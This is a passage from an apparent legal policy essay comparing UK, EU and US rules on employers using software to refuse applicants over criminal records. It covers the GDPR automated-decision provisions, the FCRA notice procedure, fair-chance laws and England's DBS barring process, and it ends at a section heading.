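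Ministers can also use the power to help applicants by adding safeguards, though they may not amend Article 22C. For instance, they could require employers to test vetting software for false matches and publish the results, which would bring UK law closer to Huq's proposal. At present Articles 22A to 22D let an employer automate a refusal without showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

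### The gap for criminal-offence data

The prohibition in Article 22B covers only special category data, as listed in Article 9(1) of the UK GDPR. The list includes data about a person's sex life but not about their criminal convictions. Convictions fall under Article 10, which Article 22B does not mention.

On a plain reading, an employer may let software refuse an applicant because of a conviction, as long as the employer provides the four safeguards. As in the EU, the employer still needs a legal basis for using the record, but this requirement doesn't mean that a person must make the decision.

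The stricter rule in the EU's Article 22 also omits convictions, but the article's general prohibition still covers them. The UK removed the general prohibition and kept only the stricter rule.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), supports this reading. It states that organisations may automate significant decisions, subject to two restrictions, on special category data and on recognised legitimate interests. It adds no restriction for convictions. This is evidence from an omission, and courts don't have to follow the guidance, but the wording of the legislation also supports this reading.

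Oddly, software generally may not refuse someone because they belong to a trade union, but it may refuse them because of a shoplifting conviction. Parliament could defend the difference by arguing that a conviction follows from something a court found the person had done, and is sometimes directly relevant to whether an employer can trust them. That justifies letting employers consider convictions, but it is a weaker reason for letting them do so without human involvement, since the relevance of a conviction depends so much on its age and circumstances. Article 22D gives ministers no power to add convictions to Article 22B, so closing the gap would probably take another Act.

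### Records that also reveal health or sexual life

Many criminal records contain more than an offence and a date. A hospital order shows that a court had evidence of a mental disorder, and a drug rehabilitation requirement reveals information about the person's health. An old conviction for consensual sex between men can reveal sexual orientation. If software bases a refusal even partly on such information, Article 22B applies.

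According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), organisations must comply with the rules on special category data even if they use only a small amount of it, including data they have inferred. An inference may count as special category data if the organisation intends to draw it, or to treat someone differently because of it, regardless of how confident the organisation is that the inference is correct.

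The ICO gives the example of a fraud-detection system that does not generally use special category data but sometimes picks up information about health or union membership because it handles so many records. The organisation needs an Article 22B condition for that processing. A vetting program that reads whole certificates or police files would be in a similar position. If the program reads only an offence code and a date, the organisation using it has a better argument that the decision does not rest on health data, even if the certificate contains some.

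Sexual offences are harder to classify. A conviction for one is information about a person's sexual conduct, but an employer that excludes everyone convicted of an offence on a list of serious offences may have no interest in applicants' sex lives. The ICO's test for inferences would help that employer, though not much if the software also read a police account of the applicant's relationships.

An employer could try to meet one of the Article 22B conditions, though each is awkward for vetting. Consent raises the same doubts as in the EU. For the contract condition, the ICO asks whether there is a reasonable, less intrusive alternative, and having a manager read the file is an obvious one.

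The condition that the law requires or authorises the decision is looser. The ICO accepts that a general statutory or common law power may be enough, even if the law doesn't mention automation, as long as automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use that power. English care providers have a legal duty to employ people of good character, so a care home could argue that this duty authorises the decision. It would still have to explain why software is the most reasonable way to read a single certificate, and show a substantial public interest. Sending these records to a person before any refusal is much safer.

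### Law enforcement bodies

Police forces and other bodies processing data for law enforcement purposes follow sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which the 2025 Act inserted and which took effect on the same day. As in the EU, a force checking its own job applicants usually follows the general rules instead. The law enforcement rules are more likely to apply in cases such as when a prison screens visitors to keep drugs out.

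Sections 50A to 50D use the same test of meaningful human involvement but cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or another adverse effect of similar significance. Software can therefore clear a visitor without triggering the safeguards. To use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity in these decisions, the body needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision, but it does not also have to show a substantial public interest.

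The four safeguards are the same, but a law enforcement body can omit them when necessary for one of five reasons, including to prevent crime, protect national security or avoid obstructing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A prison could therefore turn a visitor away automatically, tell them nothing about how it decided, and have an officer review the refusal later.

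In one respect this protects people better than the rules for employers do, because the review must happen even if nobody asks for it. But the visitor may never know about the review or get a chance to explain a mistake, so the officer may see only the data that caused the software's error.

The intelligence services, which vet their own recruits, are subject to an even looser rule. Under the 2025 Act, their decisions count as entirely automated only if a human has no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The restriction would apparently not apply if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

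### Guidance that is still a draft

Neither the ICO's guidance on these articles nor its code of practice was final by mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft guidance on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May, according to its consultation page (ICO, 2026). In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) still gave that summer as the expected date for the final version. The ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's work on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

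The ICO's functions passed to a new body, the Information Commission, on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator has the same powers and still uses the initials ICO.

The code of practice on AI and automated decision-making will carry more weight than the guidance. Regulations that took effect on 12 May require the ICO to write the code. Once it is in force, courts must take it into account in relevant cases, and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. Arnold & Porter expect it in 2027. In the autumn, the ICO was still gathering material for it through a call for evidence on AI agents that closed on 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

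Employers must obey Articles 22A to 22D in the meantime, and a breach can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The gap for convictions comes from the legislation, so changing the guidance could not close it. But the ICO may revise its views on what counts as a decision or as meaningful involvement, and a court may disagree with them.

### The care-home applicant in England

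Suppose the care home's software reads the applicant's certificate and rejects them under the rule that excludes anyone with a theft conviction in the past ten years. This is a significant decision made solely by software, because the applicant loses the job and no person has considered the case. The theft conviction does not reveal health, ethnicity or any other special category of data, so Article 22B does not forbid the refusal. If the home has a proper legal basis for using the record, it may reject the applicant straight away, whereas the same refusal would be unlawful in the EU example.

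The home must then tell the applicant that software made the decision and that the theft was the reason. It must let them submit evidence, such as nine years of good references, and have a person review the case if they ask. The review may come too late to get them the job if the home has already hired somebody else.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making a decision. If the ten-year rule is such a rule, the home owes the applicant none of the four safeguards.

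If the court had sentenced the applicant to a community order with a drug rehabilitation requirement, and the software took that into account, the refusal would rest partly on health data. The home would then probably have to give the file to a manager before refusing the applicant. If the software considered only the theft, the applicant would get a human review only by asking for one.

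## The case for notice and individual assessment: United States law

No general federal law in the United States stops an employer from letting software refuse someone a job. Federal law regulates how screening firms compile their reports, what applicants must receive before an employer acts on a report, and when a policy on criminal records amounts to discrimination. Some states and cities also require an individualised assessment, in which the employer considers the applicant's offence, how long ago it happened, their conduct since then and the job, instead of applying a blanket rule.

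The main advantage of this approach is that applicants see the report before the employer refuses them, so they can point out that a record belongs to somebody else while the job is still open. The UK's rules, by contrast, let employers use software to refuse applicants and hear their objections afterwards. Individual assessment also helps people whose records are accurate, because they can explain what happened and what they have done since.

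### The Fair Credit Reporting Act in order

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) covers reports on a person's character and reputation as well as their credit. It applies when an employer buys a background check from an outside firm, which the Act calls a consumer reporting agency. An employer that searches a court's website itself does not have to follow the Act's procedure. In the Eightfold case, the parties dispute whether a hiring score can count as one of these reports.

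Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a document that contains nothing else, and the applicant must authorise it in writing. This is a much weaker form of consent than the GDPR's, since the employer may reject anyone who won't sign.

The employer must certify to the agency that it has made this disclosure, that it will follow the Act's procedure before refusing anyone, and that it will not use the report to break equal opportunity law. The agency may not release a report without this certification, but it generally has to rely on the employer's statement.

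The agency has its own duty to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An agency with reasonable procedures can therefore mistakenly attribute a stranger's conviction to an applicant without breaking the law. If it reports public records that are likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job, it must either tell that person at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. Federal law allows agencies to report convictions no matter how old they are.

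If the employer intends to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first send a pre-adverse action notice, with a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights. The Act does not specify how long the employer must then wait before rejecting the applicant. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which then interpreted the Act, wrote in a 1997 letter that five business days appeared reasonable, and many employers wait that long.

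After rejecting an applicant, the employer must send a final notice that names the agency and explains how to dispute the report. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate, by which time somebody else may have the job. Landlords need only send this final notice, so a prospective tenant may lose the flat before learning there was anything to correct.

A program can carry out the employer's whole procedure by sending the report, waiting five business days and sending the refusal. The FCRA does not expressly require anyone to read what the applicant writes in the meantime. Federal appeals courts disagree about the purpose of the wait. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit treated it as a chance to explain an accurate record as well as to correct a false one. In *Schumacher v. SC Data Center* (2022), the Eighth Circuit found no right to discuss accurate but damaging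 information with the employer before the refusal, a reading under which the FCRA offers little to an applicant whose conviction is reported accurately.

### The TaskUs complaint

A class action filed in Texas on 20 November 2026 turns on how much time an applicant had between the notice and the refusal. The applicant is suing TaskUs, an outsourcing company that had offered him a job and bought a report on him from the screening firm First Advantage. Romero (2026), in *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe*, sets out the sequence that the complaint alleges:

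| Date and time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | TaskUs offers the job and orders the check |
| 5 September | First Advantage finishes the report and sends it to TaskUs |
| 7 September, 3:43 p.m. | First Advantage sends the pre-adverse action notice |
| 7 September, 3:44 p.m. | First Advantage emails the applicant that TaskUs has the report for review |
| 7 September, 3:51 p.m. | A TaskUs coordinator withdraws the offer |
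| 8 September | The applicant receives a reminder about the first notice |
| 12 September | The final notice arrives |

The applicant says he replied seven minutes after losing the offer, ready to discuss the report and his rehabilitation. According to the complaint, the coordinator answered that management had reviewed the report the previous week and decided he did not meet the criteria. The complaint also alleges that TaskUs withdrew the offer without first giving him a copy of the report, and that its certification to First Advantage was false because it had no procedure for complying. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

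According to the complaint, people made the decision to refuse him, while a separate process sent "sham notices" that no longer had any purpose. A rule requiring a human decision-maker would not have helped him, since he apparently had one, but he needed that person to wait before deciding.

The FCRA lets a successful plaintiff recover between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a financial loss. The complaint estimates that at least 2,000 people may belong to its proposed classes, so statutory damages for one wilful violation per person would total between $200,000 and $2 million, before punitive damages and legal fees. That gives employers a reason to follow the procedure even if no regulator is monitoring them.

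Other applicants made similar claims in June 2026, as Romero reported in *Applicant alleges Lowe's pulled his offer over an unseen background check* and *Applicant accuses SpartanNash of pulling job offer over unseen background check*. Plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury, which can be hard to show if the report was accurate. California's appeals courts are split on whether plaintiffs in state court need one too, and one has held that they do not, according to Fliegel and Simons (2026) in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*.

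### Where individual assessment comes from

The FCRA regulates how an employer uses a report, but it does not specify how much weight an old theft should carry. The federal law on that question grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. People with criminal records are not a protected group, but a policy that excludes them can violate Title VII through disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it.

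The leading case began when Buck Green applied to be a clerk at the Missouri Pacific Railroad in 1970. He had been to prison for refusing to join the army, and the railroad rejected anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence. Its policy excluded 53 of every 1,000 black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white applicants. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), the Eighth Circuit ruled against the blanket policy. Two years later it approved an order that let the railroad consider convictions if it took account of three factors:

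- the nature and gravity of the offence
- the time since the conviction or the end of the sentence
- the nature of the job.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, based its 2012 guidance on these factors. It recommended that employers first use the three factors to design a targeted screen, then tell anyone the screen flagged that they might be excluded, and consider their explanation. Relevant evidence included the circumstances of the offence, the person's age at the time, later work without incident and references. The EEOC did not claim that Title VII requires the second step in every case.

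Software can do the first stage. For example, a care home could use a table that covers all three factors by excluding people with theft convictions from the past ten years, but only from jobs with access to residents' rooms. The second stage considers anything the table leaves out.

Courts have not always required that second stage. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), a case about a man with a 40-year-old murder conviction who drove disabled passengers, the Third Circuit accepted that a bright-line rule could satisfy Title VII if it distinguished applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not. The transit authority won, largely because the driver had not offered expert evidence to rebut the authority's. An employer with good enough evidence about reoffending might therefore defend a fixed rule, at least in federal court.

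### The federal retreat

The federal government has withdrawn most of its support for this use of Title VII. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate impact low priority, and on 30 September that year the EEOC stopped investigating cases based solely on it, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The department argued that employers who are liable for unequal outcomes will discriminate by race to avoid them. Its opinion listed criminal-background checks among the methods that would not make employers liable merely because the results differ between groups. An employer would need to show only that the practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

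The EEOC then voted 2–1 on 28 October to rescind the 2012 guidance, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The rescission took effect immediately, but the EEOC said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance. The agency was also preparing to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring methods generally, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

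The guidance was already vulnerable because the Fifth Circuit had held in *Texas v. EEOC* (2019) that the agency had no power to issue it as a binding rule, and had barred the federal government from treating it as one. But *Green* does not depend on the guidance, and neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department can repeal Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* emphasises that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Women's Law Center likewise argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the opinion cannot change existing law.

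A rejected applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact case, but has to find a lawyer and pay for statistical evidence with little prospect of federal help. Few people refused a care job will do that. The federal retreat also creates a problem for the TaskUs plaintiff, whose complaint invokes an individual assessment grounded in EEOC guidelines. The EEOC rescinded its guidance on criminal records about three weeks before he sued, although the events he alleges happened earlier.

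JustLeadershipUSA (2026), an organisation led by formerly incarcerated people, criticised the EEOC for dropping questions that employers ought to ask, such as how long ago the offence took place. It noted that state and city laws still require case-by-case judgement, and estimated that at least 70 million Americans have an arrest or conviction history.

Some states are defending disparate impact themselves. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general said in joint guidance in September 2026 that the doctrine remains enforceable under federal and state law. New Jersey's rules, in force since December 2025, apply it to automated decision-making tools as well as other selection procedures, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

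### New York and Los Angeles

New York has required individual assessment by statute since 1976. Article 23-A of its Correction Law bars employers with ten or more employees from rejecting someone because of a conviction unless the offence is directly related to the job or hiring the person would involve an unreasonable risk to property or to people's safety or welfare.

The employer must consider eight factors when deciding whether an exception applies. They include the duties of the job, the time since the offence, its seriousness, the person's age when they committed it, any evidence of rehabilitation, and the employer's legitimate interest in protecting property and people. A rejected applicant can ask for written reasons, which the employer must supply within 30 days.

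Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, used this law against automatic refusals. After receiving information in 2013 that screening firms were applying employers' grading criteria and disqualifying people automatically, he investigated four of the largest. The firms agreed to stop sending rejection letters triggered by an automatic disqualification and to return the reports to employers for individual decisions. Employers have the duty to assess applicants, but state law also prohibits others from aiding and abetting a violation.

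An article on TLNT, a human-resources news site, gave the screening industry's view of the agreements. Its author, who wrote for a screening firm's blog, doubted that the practice was industry-wide but agreed that automation was partly to blame. Vendors had competed to offer an uninterrupted workflow even though the law required a pause.

Los Angeles's Fair Chance Initiative for Hiring Ordinance, which dates from 2017, allows an employer to look into an applicant's criminal history only after making a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer, the employer must write an assessment that links specific aspects of the applicant's record to risks in the duties of the job, give the applicant the assessment, and then wait at least five business days. If the applicant supplies new information, the employer must consider it and write a reassessment.

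The ordinance requires employers to consider at least the factors identified by the EEOC, which no longer has guidance on the subject. California's Fair Chance Act is less vulnerable to changes in federal policy because it lists the three *Green* factors itself. Like the ordinance, it requires an individual assessment and a five-day wait, but the assessment does not have to be in writing.

Neither Article 23-A nor the Los Angeles ordinance expressly requires a human to weigh the factors. An employer could have a language model go through New York's eight factors and write the assessment, and argue that this gives each applicant more individual attention than a busy manager would. The reply is that both laws put the duty on the employer, so somebody at the company should be able to adopt or reject the reasoning. The same assumption underlies New York's agreements, under which the reports went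 back to employers.

American fair-chance law is thus almost the reverse of Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Article 22 requires human involvement but allows the person to apply a harsh rule. New York law specifies which factors must be considered in the decision but leaves open whether a person must weigh them.

### State rules on automated decisions

Several states have written rules on automated decisions in general, with mixed results for people with criminal records.

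#### California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions will apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that makes a significant decision, such as one about a job or housing, without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must give notice beforehand and explain afterwards how the system reached its output. They must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. That last duty has exceptions, including for some tools that only assess a job applicant's ability to perform.

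As written, the regulations resemble UK law with an added opt-out. They will probably not cover the most common kind of criminal-record screening, in which an employer buys a report and software applies a table to it. The state's privacy act largely exempts the use of consumer reports that the FCRA already regulates, and its definition of personal information excludes lawfully available government records, which can include court files. The regulations are more likely to matter when an employer's own software combines a record with other information, such as an assessment score.

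California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover automated background screening that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They subject this screening to the state's discrimination law, including its rules on disparate impact, and employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations do not forbid automated refusals, but separate state rules presume that a bright-line exclusion is too broad if it covers convictions seven or more years old, though an employer may try to rebut that presumption.

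California's SB 7, as introduced in 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Martinez noted in Forbes that it would also have stopped them from using such a system to infer a criminal history, for example from social media posts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, according to its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers. *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files. The law does not cover hiring, so it does not help applicants rejected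 over a background check. It could help an existing employee if the employer repeats its checks and software recommends dismissal over a new record. According to Mills, the law takes effect in July 2027.

#### Colorado

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, before the Act had taken effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that makes, guides or assists a significant decision, if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with California's test, which a business can avoid by properly involving a person.

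Colorado's new AI law covers both employment and housing. Under its definitions, software that marks an applicant "not eligible" because of a conviction should be covered even if a manager signs the refusal. The law excludes databases, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), so a plain database that only returns the record may not be covered.

According to 葉, the organisation has 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and the person can seek correction of inaccurate data and a meaningful human review. The right of correction should cover false matches, but Zweifel-Keegan points out that it does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. Someone whom a model rates as untrustworthy therefore has to rely on the human review.

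Individuals cannot sue under the Colorado law, which the attorney general enforces. Until 2030, the attorney general must give organisations 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The office was still revising the detailed rules in October, when the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked it to strengthen them. The AI company xAI's lawsuit against the earlier Act was also continuing, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

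### What employers say against it

Employers worry about negligent hiring claims, in which someone harmed by an employee can sue the employer for hiring a person it knew, or should have known, to be dangerous. If jewellery goes missing at a care home that hired someone with a theft conviction, a resident's lawyer will probably find the conviction. Rejecting an honest applicant carries no risk of such a lawsuit, so a cautious employer has a financial reason to reject too many people.

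This is a real incentive, but an old conviction alone does not make an employer negligent. The victim generally has to show that the conviction made the harm foreseeable, and a record of careful assessment is useful evidence that it did not. New York law goes further by presuming that a court should exclude the conviction from evidence in a negligent-hiring case if the employer weighed the Article 23-A factors and made a reasonable, good-faith decision to hire. Other states could adopt the same presumption rather than leave employers at risk of a lawsuit whether they hire or reject the applicant.

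The US Chamber of Commerce's submission on Colorado's draft rules is mainly about cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance and would publish final rules only shortly before they took effect. He asks for at least twelve months to prepare, or for staged dates. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind it later.

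The complaint about timing is reasonable. The cost of individual assessment is easier to limit, because an employer has to assess only the applicants it is inclined to refuse, and software can clear the rest. Assessment is also cheaper than interviewing and checking a replacement, at least if the employer keeps the person it had already chosen.

Delay affects some employers more than others. TaskUs allegedly offered the job three days after the application, so a five-day wait would have been longer than the whole hiring process before the offer. A company filling many identical posts can hold one open without much trouble. A small care home short of a night carer has a stronger reason to object, though it might reasonably use temporary cover while it waits.

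Many fair-chance laws stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form, and there is evidence that this can backfire. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar black applicants rose from 7% to 43%. Employers who could not see a record seem to have used race to guess who had one. This is a serious objection to hiding records early in hiring, but not to assessing them individually after a job offer.

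### The care-home applicant in the United States

Suppose the English care home were instead in an American state with no fair-chance law, and its software rejected anyone with a theft conviction from the past ten years. Many states bar people with certain convictions from care work by statute, so assume this theft is not one of them. Because the home bought the report from a screening firm, it must send the applicant a copy and wait before refusing them. After that, the FCRA allows the software to refuse the applicant without anyone reading their reply. The applicant could bring a disparate-impact case only by showing that the rule disproportionately excludes a protected group to which they belong, and the EEOC would not investigate on the basis of disparate impact alone.

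In New York, the home could not rely on the table alone. It would have to weigh the nine years since the theft and any evidence of good conduct against the job's access to residents' belongings. It might still reject the applicant, since theft is plausibly related to that access, but it would have to give written reasons if asked.

In California, the home might never see the conviction, because screening firms there generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. The limit does not apply to some jobs in which the employer must check records, and care employers often have that duty. The state's Fair Chance Act and the Los Angeles ordinance also exclude jobs for which the law requires a check. The applicant might therefore have more protection when applying to work in the home's accounts office than when applying to look after its residents.

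From January, the home would have to explain the software's part in the refusal if it were in Colorado, and the applicant could ask for a human review. That review would come after the refusal, as in the UK.

The applicant also has a common name, so the theft conviction may be someone else's. The federal notice is most useful in that case, because the applicant would see the unfamiliar conviction in their copy of the report before losing the job, but eight minutes would not be long enough for them to respond.

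## The case for automatic disqualification, and how barring decisions are made

Some laws bar people from certain work because of a listed offence, whatever an employer thinks of them now. Many American states have such laws for care work. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the DBS keeps two barred lists, one for work with children and one for work with vulnerable adults. Some convictions automatically put people on them.

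A barred person commits a crime by seeking or doing "regulated activity", a legal category that includes teaching children and giving personal care. An employer who knowingly takes them on for such work also breaks the law.

### Why follow a rule that is sometimes wrong?

Supporters of automatic bars value certainty. Parents and offenders can both know that no school may lawfully employ someone convicted of raping a child, however well that person interviews.

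An automatic bar also protects decision-makers from pressure to make an exception, because the law does not allow one. A headteacher may want to believe a popular colleague, or worry about the school's reputation. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which published its final report in 2022, described many institutions that had put their reputations ahead of children's safety.

Schauer, who argued that supposedly individual judgements are generalisations too, also made the philosophical case for rules of this kind. One of his examples is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Many older pilots could have flown safely, so the rule grounded some of them needlessly. But testing each pilot would also have produced mistakes, because a medical test is a generalisation from other patients. The fair comparison is between the rule's mistakes and those of the people who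 would otherwise decide.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer described a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong result. This can be rational, because someone who may depart from a rule whenever it seems wrong will sometimes depart from it when it is right.

Suppose 1,000 people have a particular conviction, and 50 of them would harm someone if they worked in care. An automatic bar keeps out all 50, along with 950 people who would have done no harm. Now suppose caseworkers can make exceptions, and they admit 396 of the harmless people and four of the dangerous ones. Whether this is better than an automatic bar depends on how well the caseworkers choose and how bad the harm is. I doubt many people would accept the risk if the conviction were for raping a child, but many would if it were for leaving a child at home alone for an hour.

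Another argument for rules is equal treatment, since a person cannot change the result by hiring a better solicitor. Schauer defended treating people alike despite real differences between them. That is harder to accept when the offence is an old theft than when it is so serious that little else could outweigh it.

The usual objection to automatic disqualification is that it catches people it has no good reason to catch, but it can also be too narrow. Parliament passed the *Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006*, which created the present barred lists, after a school caretaker, Ian Huntley, murdered two girls in Soham in 2002. Police had known of several allegations of sexual offences against him, but he had not been convicted of any. An automatic bar based on convictions would not have stopped him, so the Act also needed a way to bar people by judgement.

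A bar protects people only if somebody checks the list. In his *Independent Review of the Disclosure and Barring Regime* (2023), written for the government, Bailey noted that many employers have no legal duty to run a check. Self-employed people such as private tutors could not then get a check against the lists, and he recommended allowing this.

### Three ways onto a barred list

The DBS's guidance describes two kinds of automatic bar, usually shortened to "autobar", and a discretionary process for everyone else.

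| | Automatic bar without representations | Automatic bar with representations | Discretionary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A conviction or caution for one of the gravest listed offences | A conviction or caution for another listed offence | Evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm |
| Does the person need a link to regulated activity? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to respond before the bar | None | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
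| If the person sends nothing | The question does not arise | The DBS must bar them | The DBS bars them if it considers this appropriate |
| Right of appeal | None | For errors of law or fact | For errors of law or fact |

The offence of raping a child leads to a bar without representations. Once the DBS is satisfied that the person has such a conviction or caution, it "must include the person" in the list under the Act. The DBS cannot make an exception, even for someone who has never worked with children and has no plans to.

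The best defence of automatic disqualification is that the person has already had a hearing. A criminal court tried them with a lawyer present and required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The only remaining question is whether they are now safe, and Parliament has decided not to take the risk. This defence is weaker for cautions, because police give them without a trial to people who admit an offence. Someone may accept a caution to get home from the police station, without realising that it could end their career.

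An automatic bar with representations reverses the usual burden. The DBS treats the offence itself as sufficient reason to intend to bar the person, so it does not have to show that they are dangerous. It checks that they have worked in regulated activity, or might in future, and writes to invite representations. The person can send court transcripts, probation reports, medical assessments or references, but cannot use this process to dispute the conviction. If they only deny the offence, and nothing else suggests that a bar would be inappropriate, the DBS will bar them.

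If the person does give a substantial reason, staff reassess the case. Staff may close it early if the circumstances of the offence make a bar clearly disproportionate, or carry out a risk assessment like the one in discretionary cases. The share of people who avoid a bar at this stage would be good evidence of whether the list of offences is too broad.

The DBS must bar the person if they send no representations within eight weeks, plus two days for the post, although it may extend this deadline. Someone with a strong case who doesn't respond because they are ill, move house or set the letter aside is therefore barred just as someone with no case would be. Unlock, a charity for people with convictions, warns that the process can be hard to navigate. Its guide says that people can make representations "besides cases of autobar offences", but doesn't mention there that many of those offences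 also carry the right. The DBS would have to bar anyone who relied on that sentence and sent nothing.

Every bar lasts for life unless the DBS removes it. A barred person can normally ask for a review after one year if they were under 18 when barred, after five years if 18 to 24, and after ten years if older.

### How the DBS decides a discretionary case

Most discretionary cases begin with a referral from an employer, a local authority or a professional regulator. Employers in regulated activity have a legal duty to refer anyone they dismiss or move because the person harmed a child or vulnerable adult, or might do so. An application for an Enhanced certificate can also start a case if it reveals worrying information.

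The typical process has five stages, and the DBS can close the case at any of them.

In the initial assessment, a caseworker checks whether the DBS has legal power to act. The person must have a past, present or possible future link to regulated activity, and there must be evidence either of "relevant conduct" or that the person's thoughts or beliefs present a risk of harm. Relevant conduct includes endangering a child and behaviour that would endanger a child if repeated towards one. The adults' list has equivalent rules.

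The DBS has no power to investigate, so it relies on documents that other bodies supply, such as witness statements, minutes of disciplinary hearings and police records. It must accept convictions, cautions and the findings of certain regulators as fact. It decides for itself whether other allegations are true on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely true than not.

The DBS can bar someone for conduct of which a jury acquitted them, because a criminal court requires much stronger proof than the DBS does. An automatic bar requires a conviction or an admission, and in that respect the automatic rule protects an accused person better than individual judgement does.

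**Assessing future risk.** Once the DBS has established harmful conduct or a risk of harm, a caseworker may use its Structured Judgement Process to look for long-term risk factors in four groups, which the DBS calls predispositional, cognitive, emotional and behavioural. The caseworker records "definite concerns" if a factor is present and the conduct would probably not have happened without it, and "some concerns" if the signs are weaker or other material reduces them.

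The remaining rating, "no concerns", covers both a factor that is absent and a factor on which there is no information. A file with little information can therefore make someone look safer than they are. If the DBS has too little material, or if the behaviour seems to present an unacceptable risk anyway, it can skip the assessment and move straight towards a bar. The decision then relies even more on the caseworker's own view. How much the tool improves that view depends on whether its factors predict harm.

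**Representations.** If the DBS thinks a bar is appropriate, it sends the person a "minded to bar" letter. The letter sets out the DBS's findings, reasons and legal powers, and encloses all the information it relied on. The person has eight weeks to reply and can get help from a friend, union or solicitor. The DBS can hear them in person if fairness requires it, for example if a disability prevents them from writing. Most cases close before the DBS sends a letter.

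To decide whether to bar someone, the caseworker reassesses the case in light of any reply and applies what the DBS calls the appropriateness test. The caseworker considers what specifically the person might do without a bar, how much harm that would cause, and whether something less restrictive, such as supervision by a professional regulator, would be enough. The aim is to prevent harm, and the DBS tells its staff not to use a bar as punishment.

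Staff also consider whether a reasonable member of the public who knew all the facts would lose confidence in the system because of the decision. I find this the least convincing part of the test. The public's view may be based on the risk, which the caseworker has already counted, or on disgust at what the person did, and counting that disgust comes close to the punishment that the test is supposed to exclude. The DBS seems aware of this danger, because it lists cases that depend on public confidence among those that staff may refer to a committee of board members. Others include cases where a jury found the person not guilty and cases where the risk assessment and the caseworker disagree.

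People considered for barring get far more individual attention than most job applicants, but the decisions are still sometimes wrong. In *HZ v Disclosure & Barring Service* (2025), for instance, the Upper Tribunal upheld a person's bar from working with adults but removed them from the children's list because of mistakes of fact and law.

### The nurses who were barred first and heard later

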